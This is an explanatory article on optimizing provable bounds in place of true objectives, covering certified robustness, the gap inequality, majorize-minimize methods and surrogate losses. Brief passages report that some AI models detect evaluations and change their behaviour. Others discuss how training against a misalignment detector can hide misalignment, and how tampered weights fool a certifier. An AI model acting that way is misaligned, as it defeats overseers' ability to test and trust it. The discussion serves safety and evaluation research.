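# Optimizing provable bounds instead of true objectives

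## What it means to train on a provable bound

Optimizing a provable bound is a machine learning technique used when the quantity that matters, such as a model's worst-case error, is too hard to compute. Developers instead train the model to minimize a number that they can compute and that is provably never lower than the true quantity. If that number is low, the true quantity must be low too. When a high value is good, developers maximize a number that is provably never higher than the true one. Researchers have applied the idea to image classifiers under attack, to error on unseen data (with PAC-Bayes bounds), to the reward that an agent collects and, in some proposals, to the probability that an AI system causes harm.

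### A classifier that must withstand every small change

An attacker can often make a neural network that reads handwritten digits mistake a 3 for an 8 by slightly changing the brightness of each pixel, although a person would see no difference that matters. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Developers want a network that gives the right answer on the original image and on every slightly altered version of it.

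A loss is a number that scores a single prediction, and higher is worse. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected loss is the average loss over the whole population of images the network may be given. For the 0-1 loss, this average is the error rate, or 0-1 error. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), one of the first papers to train networks on a bound of this kind, set ε at 0.1 for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst-case error, or adversarial error, is the share of images for which at least one permitted change leads to a wrong answer.

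Training for the worst case has two nested steps, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write as a single formula in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The inner step finds the permitted change to each image that makes the loss largest, and the outer step adjusts the network so that these largest losses are small on average. Finding the change is the hard part. An image in MNIST, the digit collection that Raghunathan and colleagues used, has 784 pixels in 256 shades of grey. A radius of 0.1 leaves each pixel at least 26 possible values, so every image has more than 10^1,000 permitted versions. Some methods are faster than checking every version, but the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. In 2018 exact methods could take hours on one image, even for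 networks with a few hundred hidden units, and training would have had to repeat that work at every step.

An upper bound avoids the search. The simplest example is a linear classifier with two labels, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Let f(x) be the score of the wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that the classifier errs when f(x) is above zero. If each pixel can move by at most ε, then f can rise by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. An attacker can reach this bound by brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative one, so in this case the bound equals the worst case.

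In a neural network, the effective weight of a pixel depends on which hidden units are active, and that varies from one altered image to the next. For networks with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues handled this by letting each unit's slope take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Some combinations of slopes correspond to no image within the radius, but including them cannot lower the computed maximum, so the result is still an upper bound, though it may exceed the true maximum. Replacing the network's true behaviour with a simpler set that contains it is called a relaxation. The maximum was still too hard to compute, so they used a further relaxation, a semidefinite program, to make it tractable.

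A network trained on this bound misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test digits, with a proof that no attack within the radius could push the error above 35%. A strong gradient-based attack caused errors on about 15% of the test images, so the true worst-case error on that test set lies between about 15% and 35%.

### What testing leaves open

Attacking a network and counting its mistakes takes much less computation than proving anything about it. Developers can also train the network on the altered images, a method called adversarial training. But an attack can miss alterations that would cause mistakes, so the error rate under attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and it doesn't show how much higher the worst case may be. Networks from adversarial training resist many attacks, but Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with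 Tight Convex Relaxations*, note that they remain hard to certify and sometimes fail against stronger attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues describe an arms race in which two early defences, defensive distillation and training against a one-step attack, looked effective until better attacks defeated them.

Programmers met this limit much earlier. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* (1972), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing is a very effective way to find bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". The software writer Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that testing does prove a function correct if it has few enough possible inputs to try them all. That is impossible with 10^1,000 versions of each image. AI models are also harder to test because some can now tell an evaluation from real use and adjust their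 behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the announcement of an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

A proof covers every permitted change, including those no attacker has thought of. This is why safety researchers use bounds, even though bounds take more work to compute and are usually too pessimistic.

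Training a network on the bound can make it easier to prove things about than training it in the ordinary way and attempting a proof afterwards. Dijkstra made a similar argument about programs. He said a programmer should develop the proof and the program together, because a proof added at the end is only an extra burden. Results from Raghunathan and colleagues suggest the same for neural networks. Their bound and a rival bound by Kolter and Wong each proved almost nothing about networks that had not been trained on that bound, even when those networks withstood attacks well.

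### Gap, soundness and certificates

The true target is the quantity one wants to be low, here the worst-case error. The gap is the bound minus the true target for a given model. A bound is tight if the gap is small and loose if it is large. A certificate is a bound computed for one finished model and reported as a guarantee about it, like the 35% above.

The gap depends on the model as well as the method, so a bounding method can't be called tight or loose in general. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) observed in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that earlier relaxations were loose on any network not trained against them. Their newer relaxation gave meaningful guarantees on three networks that were trained without regard to it, so the dependence on the model can be reduced.

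A method is sound if its stated bound holds in every case. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) applies the term to programs that certify one input at a time. Such a program is sound if every input that it certifies really is robust, and vacuous if it never certifies anything. A method can be both sound and vacuous, since an error bound of 100% is always true but useless.

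Soundness also depends on how accurately the proof models the system. Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray took a digit classifier and added very large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but magnify rounding errors on a computer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a second image within the certified radius that the network labelled differently when run on ordinary hardware. The same search found no such case at the usual radius in three untampered networks. The practical risk is therefore small unless an adversary controls the weights, but the certifier could not distinguish the tampered network from the untampered ones.

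Only the final certificate has to be sound, not the training loss. As Melis and colleagues explain, the leading methods now train on a mixture of attack losses and interval bounds, which carry a lower and an upper value for each neuron through the network. Such a mixture is not itself an upper bound on anything. The proof comes from a separate verifier that examines the network after training.

### How a bound differs from an ordinary proxy

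Some early defences trained networks to have a small gradient at each training image, meaning that the score changes little there. They used this gradient as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for vulnerability. The gradients shrank, but the score now curved sharply just beside the training images, so the proxy understated the harm an attacker could do by moving a short distance away. A sound bound cannot understate the harm. The bound of Raghunathan and colleagues covers the steepest gradient anywhere within the radius, not just at the image.

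A sound bound can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one network has a true worst-case error of 10% and a bound of 60%, while another has a true error of 20% and a bound of 30%. Minimizing the bound selects the second network, which has twice the true error. Raghunathan and colleagues found a real case when they exchanged networks with Kolter and Wong, whose bound uses linear programs. Each group had trained a network of the same architecture on its own bound.

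| Network trained on | Error under attack | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Both bounds are valid for both networks, but they rank the networks in opposite order, so at least one ranking must be wrong. The true error lies between 15% and 35% for the network trained on the semidefinite bound and between 22% and 26% for the other. Because these ranges overlap, the figures are not enough to determine which ranking is wrong. They do show that a network's score depends strongly on whether it was trained on the bound used to score it.

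The general danger of optimizing a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, after a remark economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code and so made line counts a worse guide to productivity. One cause is that the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. Another, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats as harder to anticipate, is that strong optimization leads outside the range where the correlation held. The law has exceptions. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that as a proxy goes to its extreme, the true goal may still reach its maximum, stall below it, or fall to its minimum, depending on how the goal and its discrepancy from the proxy vary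 together and on how common very large discrepancies are.

A bound differs from the true objective by a gap whose sign is fixed. Arbital attributes the failure of proxies to models whose true merit the proxy overstates, since strong optimization tends to select them. A sound upper bound on harm never makes a model look better than it is, but it does make models look worse, by differing amounts. The bound equals the true harm plus the gap, so reducing the gap lowers the bound exactly as much as reducing the harm by the same amount.

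Raghunathan and colleagues defend upper bounds by arguing that minimizing a lower bound draws training towards models whose weaknesses the attack fails to find, whereas minimizing an upper bound steers it away from models that are hard to prove anything about. The second error is safer. However, a network that they trained against attacks erred on only 11% of images under attack, fewer than their certified network, even though its semidefinite bound was far above that. Such a network may well be the more robust of the two, and training on the bound would steer away from it.

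### Three distances between a low bound and what people want

Suppose that the bound is sound and low. The result can still disappoint, and the reasons are easy to confuse.

One gap is between the formal property and what people intend. The digit reader's specification, the formal statement of what the system should do, covers changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Raghunathan and colleagues call this a proxy for changes that people cannot perceive. A digit shifted sideways by two pixels looks the same to a person, but many of its pixels change by far more than 0.1, so the certificate does not cover it, and improving the bound would not help. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates research on defining a system's purpose from research on checking that the system works as specified. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David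 (2025) consider a mismatch between specification and intent unavoidable for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated.

There is another gap between the stated objective and what training achieves. Maier and colleagues argue that in practice a model never quite minimizes the objective it is trained on, though developers commonly assume it does. They divide the shortfall, which statisticians call the excess risk, by its causes. Approximation error occurs when no model of the chosen type can represent the best solution, estimation error when training uses a finite sample instead of the whole population, and optimization error when the training algorithm stops short of the best parameters. From this shortfall and the mismatch with human intentions, they conclude that developers need to limit how hard they optimize general-purpose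 systems, since nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization does harm. Their theorems cover particular families of distributions, as they acknowledge, and the extension to real systems is a conjecture.

A certificate is computed for the network that training actually produced, so a poor optimizer makes the certified figure worse but still valid. The certificate does not account for estimation error. The 35% figure holds for 10,000 particular test images, and a claim about new images also needs a statistical argument.

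The remaining distance, from the bound to the formal property, is the gap. Research on optimizing bounds is mostly about this gap, which causes difficulty when it differs between models. If it were the same for every model, the model with the lowest bound would also have the lowest true error, however loose the bound.

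## How much is lost when a bound is minimized in place of the target

The gap between the bound and the target differs between models, but a short calculation limits how much error this can add. For a model x, let f(x) be the target (its true error), u(x) the bound, and g(x) = u(x) − f(x) the gap, which is never negative. Let x* be the model with the lowest true error and x_u the model with the lowest bound. Developers want x*, but minimizing the bound gives them x_u, so the loss is the extra error, f(x_u) − f(x*).

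### The gap inequality

1. By the definition of the gap, f(x_u) = u(x_u) − g(x_u).
2. No model has a lower bound than x_u, so u(x_u) ≤ u(x*). Therefore f(x_u) ≤ u(x*) − g(x_u).
3. By the definition of the gap again, u(x*) = f(x*) + g(x*). Putting this into the second line and moving f(x*) to the left gives the result:

f(x_u) − f(x*) ≤ g(x*) − g(x_u)

A model's gap is its bound minus its true error. Choosing the model with the lowest bound instead of the best model adds at most the best model's gap minus the chosen model's gap to the error. This limit ignores the difference between the two models' bounds, so it is exact when those bounds are equal. If training stops slightly above the lowest bound, the limit grows by the same amount.

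If every model has the same gap, the right-hand side is zero and nothing is lost. In general the loss can't exceed g(x*), the gap at the true optimum, because g(x_u) is never negative. A bound may therefore be extremely loose on bad models without adding to the loss.

Minimizing a bound does harm when good models have large gaps between the bound and their true error. A model with higher true error gets a lower bound than a better model whenever its gap is smaller by more than the difference in error. Minimizing the bound therefore favours models with small gaps, whether or not they are good. Gaps can differ greatly between models. In the exchange of networks with Kolter and Wong, the semidefinite bound had a gap of at most 20 points on the network trained with that bound and at least 67 points on the other.

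Some guarantees limit the ratio of the bound to the target instead of the difference. If the bound is at most c times the target at x*, then f(x_u) ≤ u(x_u) ≤ u(x*) ≤ c·f(x*), so the chosen model has at most c times the lowest possible error. With c = 3 and a lowest possible error of 5%, the chosen model errs at most 15% of the time. *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013) proves a result of this form for choosing the permitted set of items with the lowest target value. The factor can differ between sets, but only the optimal set's factor affects the guarantee. If the search minimizes the bound only to within a factor β, the guaranteed factor becomes βc.

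The inequality is also why a sound bound is safer to optimize than an ordinary estimate. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a two-term limit on the loss from optimizing any proxy. The first term is small if at least one good choice gets a score close to its true value. The second is the largest overestimate of any choice. The paper maximizes a value, so an overestimate there corresponds to an error estimate that is too low here. A sound bound never underestimates the error, so the second term can't add to the loss. The loss is therefore small as long as one near-optimal model has a small gap, even if the bound is loose for other models, including the best one.

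Buckman and colleagues expect the second term to matter in practice, because most tasks have far more bad options than good ones and too little data to evaluate them all. An optimizer that uses plain estimates will probably find an option that looks good because of estimation error, and that option will probably be bad.

### An example with three models

Suppose a developer must choose among three classifiers for a task with two equally common labels. An accurate model has a true error of 5% and a middling one has 20%. The third is a constant predictor, which gives every input the same label and so is wrong half the time. The constant predictor's gap is zero because no change to an input can change its answer and a reasonable bounding method will detect this. The table gives the bounds for two sets of gaps, in percentage points.

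| Model | True error | Bound with gaps 40, 5, 0 | Bound with gaps 60, 35, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5% | 45% | 65% |
| Middling | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the first set of gaps, the middling model has the lowest bound. The developer loses 20 − 5 = 15 points, while the inequality allows a loss of up to 40 − 5 = 35. With the second set, the constant predictor has the lowest bound, although it ignores its input. The loss is 50 − 5 = 45 points, and the inequality allows up to 60 − 0 = 60. In each case, the actual loss is below the maximum by the difference between the best model's bound and the chosen model's bound, which is 45 − 25 = 20 points in the first case and 65 − 50 = 15 in the second.

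The average gap is a poor predictor of how much is lost by minimizing the bound. In the first set, the gaps average 15 points and minimizing the bound selects the wrong model. If every model had a gap of 40 points, the bounds would be 45%, 60% and 90%, and minimizing the bound would select the accurate model.

Even a poorly chosen model has a true error no higher than its bound. The middling model provably errs at most 25% of the time, and the constant predictor at most 50%. With the first set of gaps, the middling model is the right choice for a developer who must prove an error below 30%, because no available proof puts the accurate model's error below that threshold. Minimizing the bound always gives the best available guarantee, but developers can't tell from it how much accuracy they gave up, because computing g(x*) would require the true target.

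Choosing the model with the lowest bound can break the guarantee when each bound holds only with high probability, as bounds on new data do. Suppose a developer computes bounds for 100 models, and each bound has an independent 5% chance of failing. The probability that at least one fails is above 99%, and because a failed bound is too low, picking the lowest tends to pick a failure. The bound must therefore hold for all candidates at once. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) proves such a bound, which adds a correction to each candidate's cross-validation error, the average error on portions of the data left out of training in turn. The correction depends on stability, meaning how little a model's losses change when training omits one portion. Among candidates with the same cross-validation error, the most stable one gets the lowest bound, so the bound again favors small gaps.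 Because the bound may be too pessimistic, the method uses separate held-out data to decide how much weight to give stability, rather than simply minimizing the bound.

### When the bound touches the target

The derivation doesn't use the fact that x* is the best model, so the same three steps show that f(x_u) − f(y) ≤ g(y) − g(x_u) for any other model y. If y is the current model during training and its gap is zero, minimizing the bound can't produce a model with a higher true error than y.

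Majorize-minimize algorithms ensure this at every step. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) describes them as building an upper bound that holds everywhere and equals the target at the current point, minimizing it, and then building a new bound at the point they reach. Wu and Lange (2010), in *The MM Alternative to EM*, write the guarantee as a chain of relations, in the notation used here f(new) ≤ u(new) ≤ u(old) = f(old). The first relation holds because u is an upper bound on f, the second because the step lowered u, and the last because u equals f at the old point. The guarantee only requires the step to lower the bound, which helps when the exact minimum cannot be computed.

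The slope of f(x) = log(1 + e^x) changes at a rate of at most 1/4, so the parabola f(y) + f′(y)(x − y) + (x − y)²/8 lies on or above f everywhere and touches it at x = y. For y = 0.5, where f is 0.974, the parabola has its minimum of 0.199 at about x = −1.99, where f is 0.128. Because the parabola is never below f, the gap that opened during the step could only mean that f fell further than the parabola did.

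The best-known case is expectation-maximization (EM), which fits models that contain hidden variables, such as the unrecorded cluster each image belongs to when sorting images into clusters. The target is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model makes the observed data probable. Computing it directly means summing over every possible value of the hidden variables, which is usually infeasible. *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning* (Hu and Xing, 2021) derives the standard upper bound, which uses an auxiliary distribution q, a guess about the hidden variables given the data. The bound exceeds the target by exactly the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between q and the model's own distribution over the hidden variables given the data. The expectation step closes this gap by setting q equal to the model's distribution. The maximization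 step then holds q fixed and changes the model's parameters to lower the bound.

*On the Convergence of Bound Optimization Algorithms* (Salakhutdinov, Roweis and Ghahramani, 2012) states that methods of this kind "never worsen the objective function". They may still be slow. EM takes very small steps when the hidden variables carry most of the information, and it can settle in a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

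An update rule without such a bound isn't guaranteed to improve the objective at every step. Wu and Lange apply one rule to two statistical families. For the first, a truncated Poisson distribution, the rule is the maximization form of a majorize-minimize algorithm, and the log-likelihood rises at every step until it converges. For the second, a logarithmic distribution, the first step lowers the log-likelihood from −15.5 to −24.3. It later converges at −9.0, so losing the guarantee doesn't always lead to a bad final answer.

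If the bound does not touch the target at the current model, a single step that lowers the bound can raise the target by as much as g(old), the gap at that model. In variational EM, a gap usually remains after the expectation step because q is restricted to a simpler family when the exact distribution is too hard to compute. The next step may then lower the bound by shrinking the gap while making the likelihood worse. Similarly, the relaxations used in certified training do not in general equal the worst-case loss of the current network, so a training step that improves the bound may make the network less robust.

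However, it is not always desirable for the bound to touch the target at every step. *Generalized Majorization-Minimization* (Naderi, He and colleagues, 2015) requires only the first bound to touch. Each later bound must lie no higher than the previous one at the current point. The target may then rise between steps, but never above its starting value, because the bounds start there and keep falling. This looser rule leaves many valid bounds to choose from, even at random, which makes it easier to escape a poor local minimum. In experiments on clustering and on image classifiers with hidden variables, the generalized method consistently beat the ordinary one and depended less on the starting point. The paper also proves that, for suitably smooth problems, the gap between the bound and the target shrinks to zero as the method converges, whereas bounds in certified training have no comparable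 guarantee.

### A bound as an objective and a bound as a test

Developers can also train the model without the bound, compute the bound once at the end, and reject the model if the bound exceeds a limit. With a limit of 30% and the first set of gaps above, only the middling model passes. Rejecting the accurate model is a waste, since its true error is 5%, but the test doesn't change the model's weights. Training on the bound would change them, and would raise the true error by one point if that reduced the gap by two.

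The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar distinction for tests of whether an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose 10% of training ideas produce an aligned system, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 systems, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose developers penalize failing the test during training, and every misaligned system that fails is only a small change away from a misaligned one that passes. The post estimates that training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, so a system that passes will have close to the original 10% chance of being aligned. This estimate is a judgement about how training behaves, and unlike the 50% it can't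 be calculated from the assumptions.

Training on a detector like this one can make a pass meaningless. A sound bound avoids this problem because its proof covers every model, so training can't produce a model whose bound is within the limit but whose true error exceeds it. Training on the bound can still harm qualities that the bound doesn't account for, such as how far the true error falls below the certified figure.

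A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against the rule that one should never train on a test. The odds that a passing system is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times likelier aligned systems are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test may reduce that multiplier and still help if it raises the odds before the test by a larger factor. The reply also points out that rejecting systems means training more of them. In the example above only 18% of systems pass, so developers would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one. It adds that the runs may not be independent, since the same people devise the ideas, and each failure is then evidence that the remaining ideas are bad too.

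Certification bounds are hard to use purely as tests, mainly because they would reject too many networks. The early bounds only worked on networks trained on them, so a strict limit would have rejected nearly every other network. Developers train on such bounds largely because they would otherwise have no network that passes.

The two uses also overlap. A developer who produces many models and keeps the one with the lowest bound is minimizing the bound over that collection, so the gap inequality applies. But gradient descent on the bound can move step by step towards a model with a high error and a tiny gap, whereas a handful of finished models may not include one.

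### Whether tighter bounds would solve the problem

If the gap between the bound and the target were zero for every model, minimizing the bound would also minimize the target. Tightening that leaves some gaps improves the choice of model only if it changes which model has the lowest bound.

With gaps of 60, 35 and 0 points for the accurate, middling and constant models, minimizing the bound selects the constant predictor. Shrinking every gap by 10% doesn't change the selection, since the bounds become 59%, 51.5% and 50%. Shrinking them by 20% gives bounds of 53%, 48% and 50%, so the middling model is selected. The accurate model is selected only when the gaps shrink by more than 40%. Shrinking them further lowers that model's bound but doesn't change the selection.

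Tightening a bound more for some models than for others can lead to a worse choice. Suppose every model has a gap of 40 points, and the accurate model has the lowest bound, 45%. A new method then cuts the middling model's gap to 5 points and the constant predictor's to zero, but leaves the accurate model's unchanged. The new bound is at least as tight for every model, but minimizing it selects the middling model. The certificate improves from 45% to 25% while the true error rises from 5% to 20%. If training finds the minimum, a tighter bound always gives a certificate at least as good, but the true error may be higher.

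Tightening the bound helps in some real cases. Classifiers usually train on the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Le Roux (2016), in *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers*, treats it as an upper bound on classification error that is exact when the model gives all labels equal probability, as it roughly does at the start of training. As the model learns, the bound loosens and puts too much weight on examples the model gets badly wrong. With two labels and the bound scaled to be exact at 50%, an example whose correct label gets a probability of 1% adds about 2.5 to the bound, though it can count as at most one error. Le Roux updates the bound during training, so that learning becomes a series of minimizations, and gets better classification rates. The improvement fits the inequality, because the bound was looser for some examples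 than for others, which distorted the ranking of models.

In other cases, how closely a bound follows the changes in the target has mattered more than how tight it is. *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (2018) compares two bounds on test error as tools for choosing a classifier's settings. One bound becomes loose when one of the settings is large, but it seemed to follow changes in the test error more closely than the other when that setting was small. On one dataset, minimizing it led to a test error of around 12%, much lower than the other bound achieved. In the lecture slides *Remarks on Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet writes, "What matters is the location of the minimum". Bousquet sees little hope that typical bounds will get that location right, and advises using cross-validation where possible.

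The calculation also assumes that training can find the model with the lowest bound. This is often false for neural networks, and training with some tighter relaxations produces worse networks because the resulting bounds are harder to optimize.

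## Surrogate losses that do lead to low error

Developers train almost every classifier on a substitute for its error rate. With two labels, written +1 and −1, a classifier gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts the sign of that score. The margin is the score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The 0-1 loss drops from 1 to 0 as the margin rises past zero and is flat everywhere else. A small change to the classifier therefore usually leaves the error rate unchanged, and training can't use the gradient to reduce errors. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is also NP-hard in general.

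A surrogate loss replaces the jump with a curve φ that is easier to minimize. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α), where α is the margin. Squaring it gives the squared hinge loss, and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, e^(−α). All three equal 1 at margin zero and are never below the 0-1 loss, so the average surrogate loss is an upper bound on the error rate. They are also convex, meaning the curve never bends downwards. If the scores are linear in the classifier's weights, the average loss is also convex in the weights, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one.

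### When the minimizer predicts the right label

The standard analysis comes from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. It begins with a single input x whose label is +1 with probability η. A score of α then has an expected loss of

ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

Predicting the likelier label gives the fewest errors, so the score should be positive when η is above one half and negative when η is below it. A surrogate is calibrated if, for every η other than one half, restricting the score to zero or the wrong sign raises the lowest expected loss. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

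The slope of the expected loss at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and +1 is the more likely label, this slope is negative, so a slightly positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Because the expected loss is convex, every negative score has a higher expected loss than a score of zero.

This argument breaks down if φ has a corner at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for margins up to zero and e^(−α) for positive margins. It is convex, decreasing and never below the 0-1 loss. But when η, the probability of +1, is 60%, a score of zero has an expected loss of 1, while a score of 0.1 has about 1.03 and a score of −0.1 about 1.09. The minimum is at zero, which predicts neither label, as it is whenever η is between one third and two thirds. With η at 60%, a tiny negative score is almost optimal for the surrogate but predicts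 the less likely label. An upper bound on the error can therefore be convex and exact at margin zero and still have the wrong minimizer.

The converse is more reassuring, since multiplying any calibrated loss by a suitable constant turns it into an upper bound on the 0-1 loss.

A calibrated loss can be a very loose bound and still have the right minimizer. Suppose that every input has a 60% chance of carrying the label +1. The lowest possible error rate is 40%, but the lowest expected exponential loss is 2√(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.98, which is almost useless as a bound on the error rate. With a gap of 58 points, the gap inequality alone would allow the minimizer to make far more errors than necessary, but the minimizer predicts +1 everywhere and so achieves the 40% error rate.

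### From excess surrogate risk to excess error

Training stops short of the minimum, so developers also need to know how many extra errors a near-minimizer can make. Let R(f) be the error rate of f and R* the lowest error rate of any function. Let R_φ(f) and R_φ* be the corresponding values for the expected surrogate loss. Bartlett and colleagues prove that for every function f and every distribution of the data,

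ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*.

The left side contains the excess error and the right side is the excess surrogate risk. The function ψ depends only on the loss. For a convex calibrated loss,

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2),

where H(η) is the lowest expected loss at an input with label probability η. Suppose the two labels' probabilities differ by θ at some input. Predicting the less likely one adds θ to the error there. The wrong-sided score with the lowest surrogate loss is zero, where the loss is φ(0), so the mistake adds at least φ(0) − H to the surrogate risk. Because ψ is convex, the inequality still holds after averaging over inputs.

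With probabilities of 60% and 40%, θ is 0.2. The lowest expected hinge loss is 0.8, so the mistake adds at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to the surrogate risk, the same amount it adds to the error. For the squared hinge loss, the minimum is 0.96 and the mistake can add as little as 0.04. For the exponential loss, it can add as little as 0.02. In general, ψ(θ) is |θ| for the hinge loss, and the absolute value can be dropped because excess error is never negative.

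| Loss | Lowest expected loss at η = 0.6 | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed by an excess surrogate risk of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.80 | θ | 0.05 |
| Squared hinge | 0.96 | θ² | 0.22 |
| Exponential | 0.98 | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.31 |

A developer using the hinge loss must halve the excess surrogate risk to halve the bound on excess error. With the squared hinge loss, the developer must cut the excess surrogate risk to a quarter, and roughly the same is true of the exponential loss when the excess is small.

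These limits can't be improved without assumptions about the data. Suppose that every input has the label +1 with probability 61.2%, and that a classifier gives every input a score just below zero. Its squared hinge risk is about 1 and the lowest possible is 0.95, so the excess risk is 0.05. Its error rate is 61.2% and the lowest possible is 38.8%, so the excess error is 22 percentage points.

The guarantee is stronger when few inputs have two almost equally likely labels. If the likelier label always has a probability of at least 75%, each mistake adds some amount θ ≥ 0.5 to the error and at least θ² to the squared hinge risk. The excess error is then at most twice the excess surrogate risk, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.05 limits the excess error to 0.10 instead of 0.22. Bartlett and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the limit on excess error tightens gradually as near-ties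 become rarer.

### When the best function is out of reach

The theorem compares a classifier with the best of all functions, but training searches only the functions that one model can represent. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that, under this restriction, the minimizer of a calibrated loss can misclassify almost every example.

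Their example needs only points on a line. In one version, 45% of the points lie at x = 0.01 with label +1 and another 45% at x = −0.01 with label −1. The remaining 10% lie further out with the labels reversed, 5% at x = 1 labelled −1 and 5% at x = −1 labelled +1. A linear classifier with score wx and w > 0 misclassifies only the outer 10%.

The hinge loss leads to the opposite choice. At w = −1, the outer points have a margin of 1 and no loss, while the inner points have a margin of −0.01 and a loss of 1.01. The average loss is 0.909, the lowest any linear classifier can reach. Every positive w has an average loss above 1, because increasing w from 0 adds far more loss on the outer points than it removes on the inner ones. The minimizer therefore misclassifies 90% of the examples, although another linear classifier misclassifies only 10%.

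The failure comes from the combination of loss and model class. The function 200x − 201x³ gives every point in the example a margin of at least 1, so it has zero hinge loss and makes no errors. Minimizing the hinge loss works once the model class includes such functions. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, with linear classifiers, minimizing any convex loss can lead to an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%, even when the best linear classifier has an error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

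Minimizing the hinge loss limits the error rate if some linear rule is right by a clear margin on most examples. Suppose scores range between −B and B, and some rule has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of examples. The hinge loss of that rule is at most B + 1 on the exceptions and zero elsewhere, so its average is at most (B + 1)ν. The hinge minimizer can't have a higher average, and its error rate is no higher than its average hinge loss. With B = 9 and ν = 1%, the minimizer errs on at most 10% of examples.

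No convex loss does much better than the hinge loss in the worst case. For any convex loss, Ben-David and colleagues construct data on which the minimizer's error is at least the smaller of (B + 1)ν/2 and 1/2, so the hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best possible. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−α)), behaves similarly when B is large. The worst case for the squared hinge loss grows with B², and for the exponential loss it grows exponentially with B. In the example on the line, a margin of 1 on the inner points requires w = 100. The limit on the error is then about 10, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

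Ben-David and colleagues argue that calibration is relevant only when the model class contains the best possible predictor. Theorists usually address this limitation by letting the class grow with the amount of data, but the resulting guarantees are typically only asymptotic.

### Guarantees for one model class

From 2022, Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong developed guarantees that take the model class into account. They call them H-consistency bounds, where H is the set of functions that the model can represent. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give the general form:

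(excess error within H) + M_error ≤ Γ((excess surrogate risk within H) + M_surrogate).

Both excesses are measured from the best member of H instead of the best of all functions. Γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero, such as t or √t. Each M is a minimizability gap, which is the lowest expected loss of any single function in H minus the average loss if the best member of H were chosen separately for each input. It depends on the loss, the model class and the data but not on any particular model, unlike the gap between a bound and its target.

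The example on the line shows why these terms are needed. Each point always carries the same label, so choosing a separate linear function for each point would bring both losses to zero. A single linear function can do no better than 0.909 on the hinge loss and 0.10 on the error rate, so these are the two minimizability gaps. For the hinge loss, Γ(t) = t. The hinge minimizer has an excess error of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and no excess surrogate risk, so the inequality becomes 0.80 + 0.10 ≤ 0 + 0.909, which is nearly tight. Even when the surrogate is minimized perfectly, the hinge loss's gap of 0.909 remains on the right-hand side, and it is large enough to allow an error rate of 0.90.

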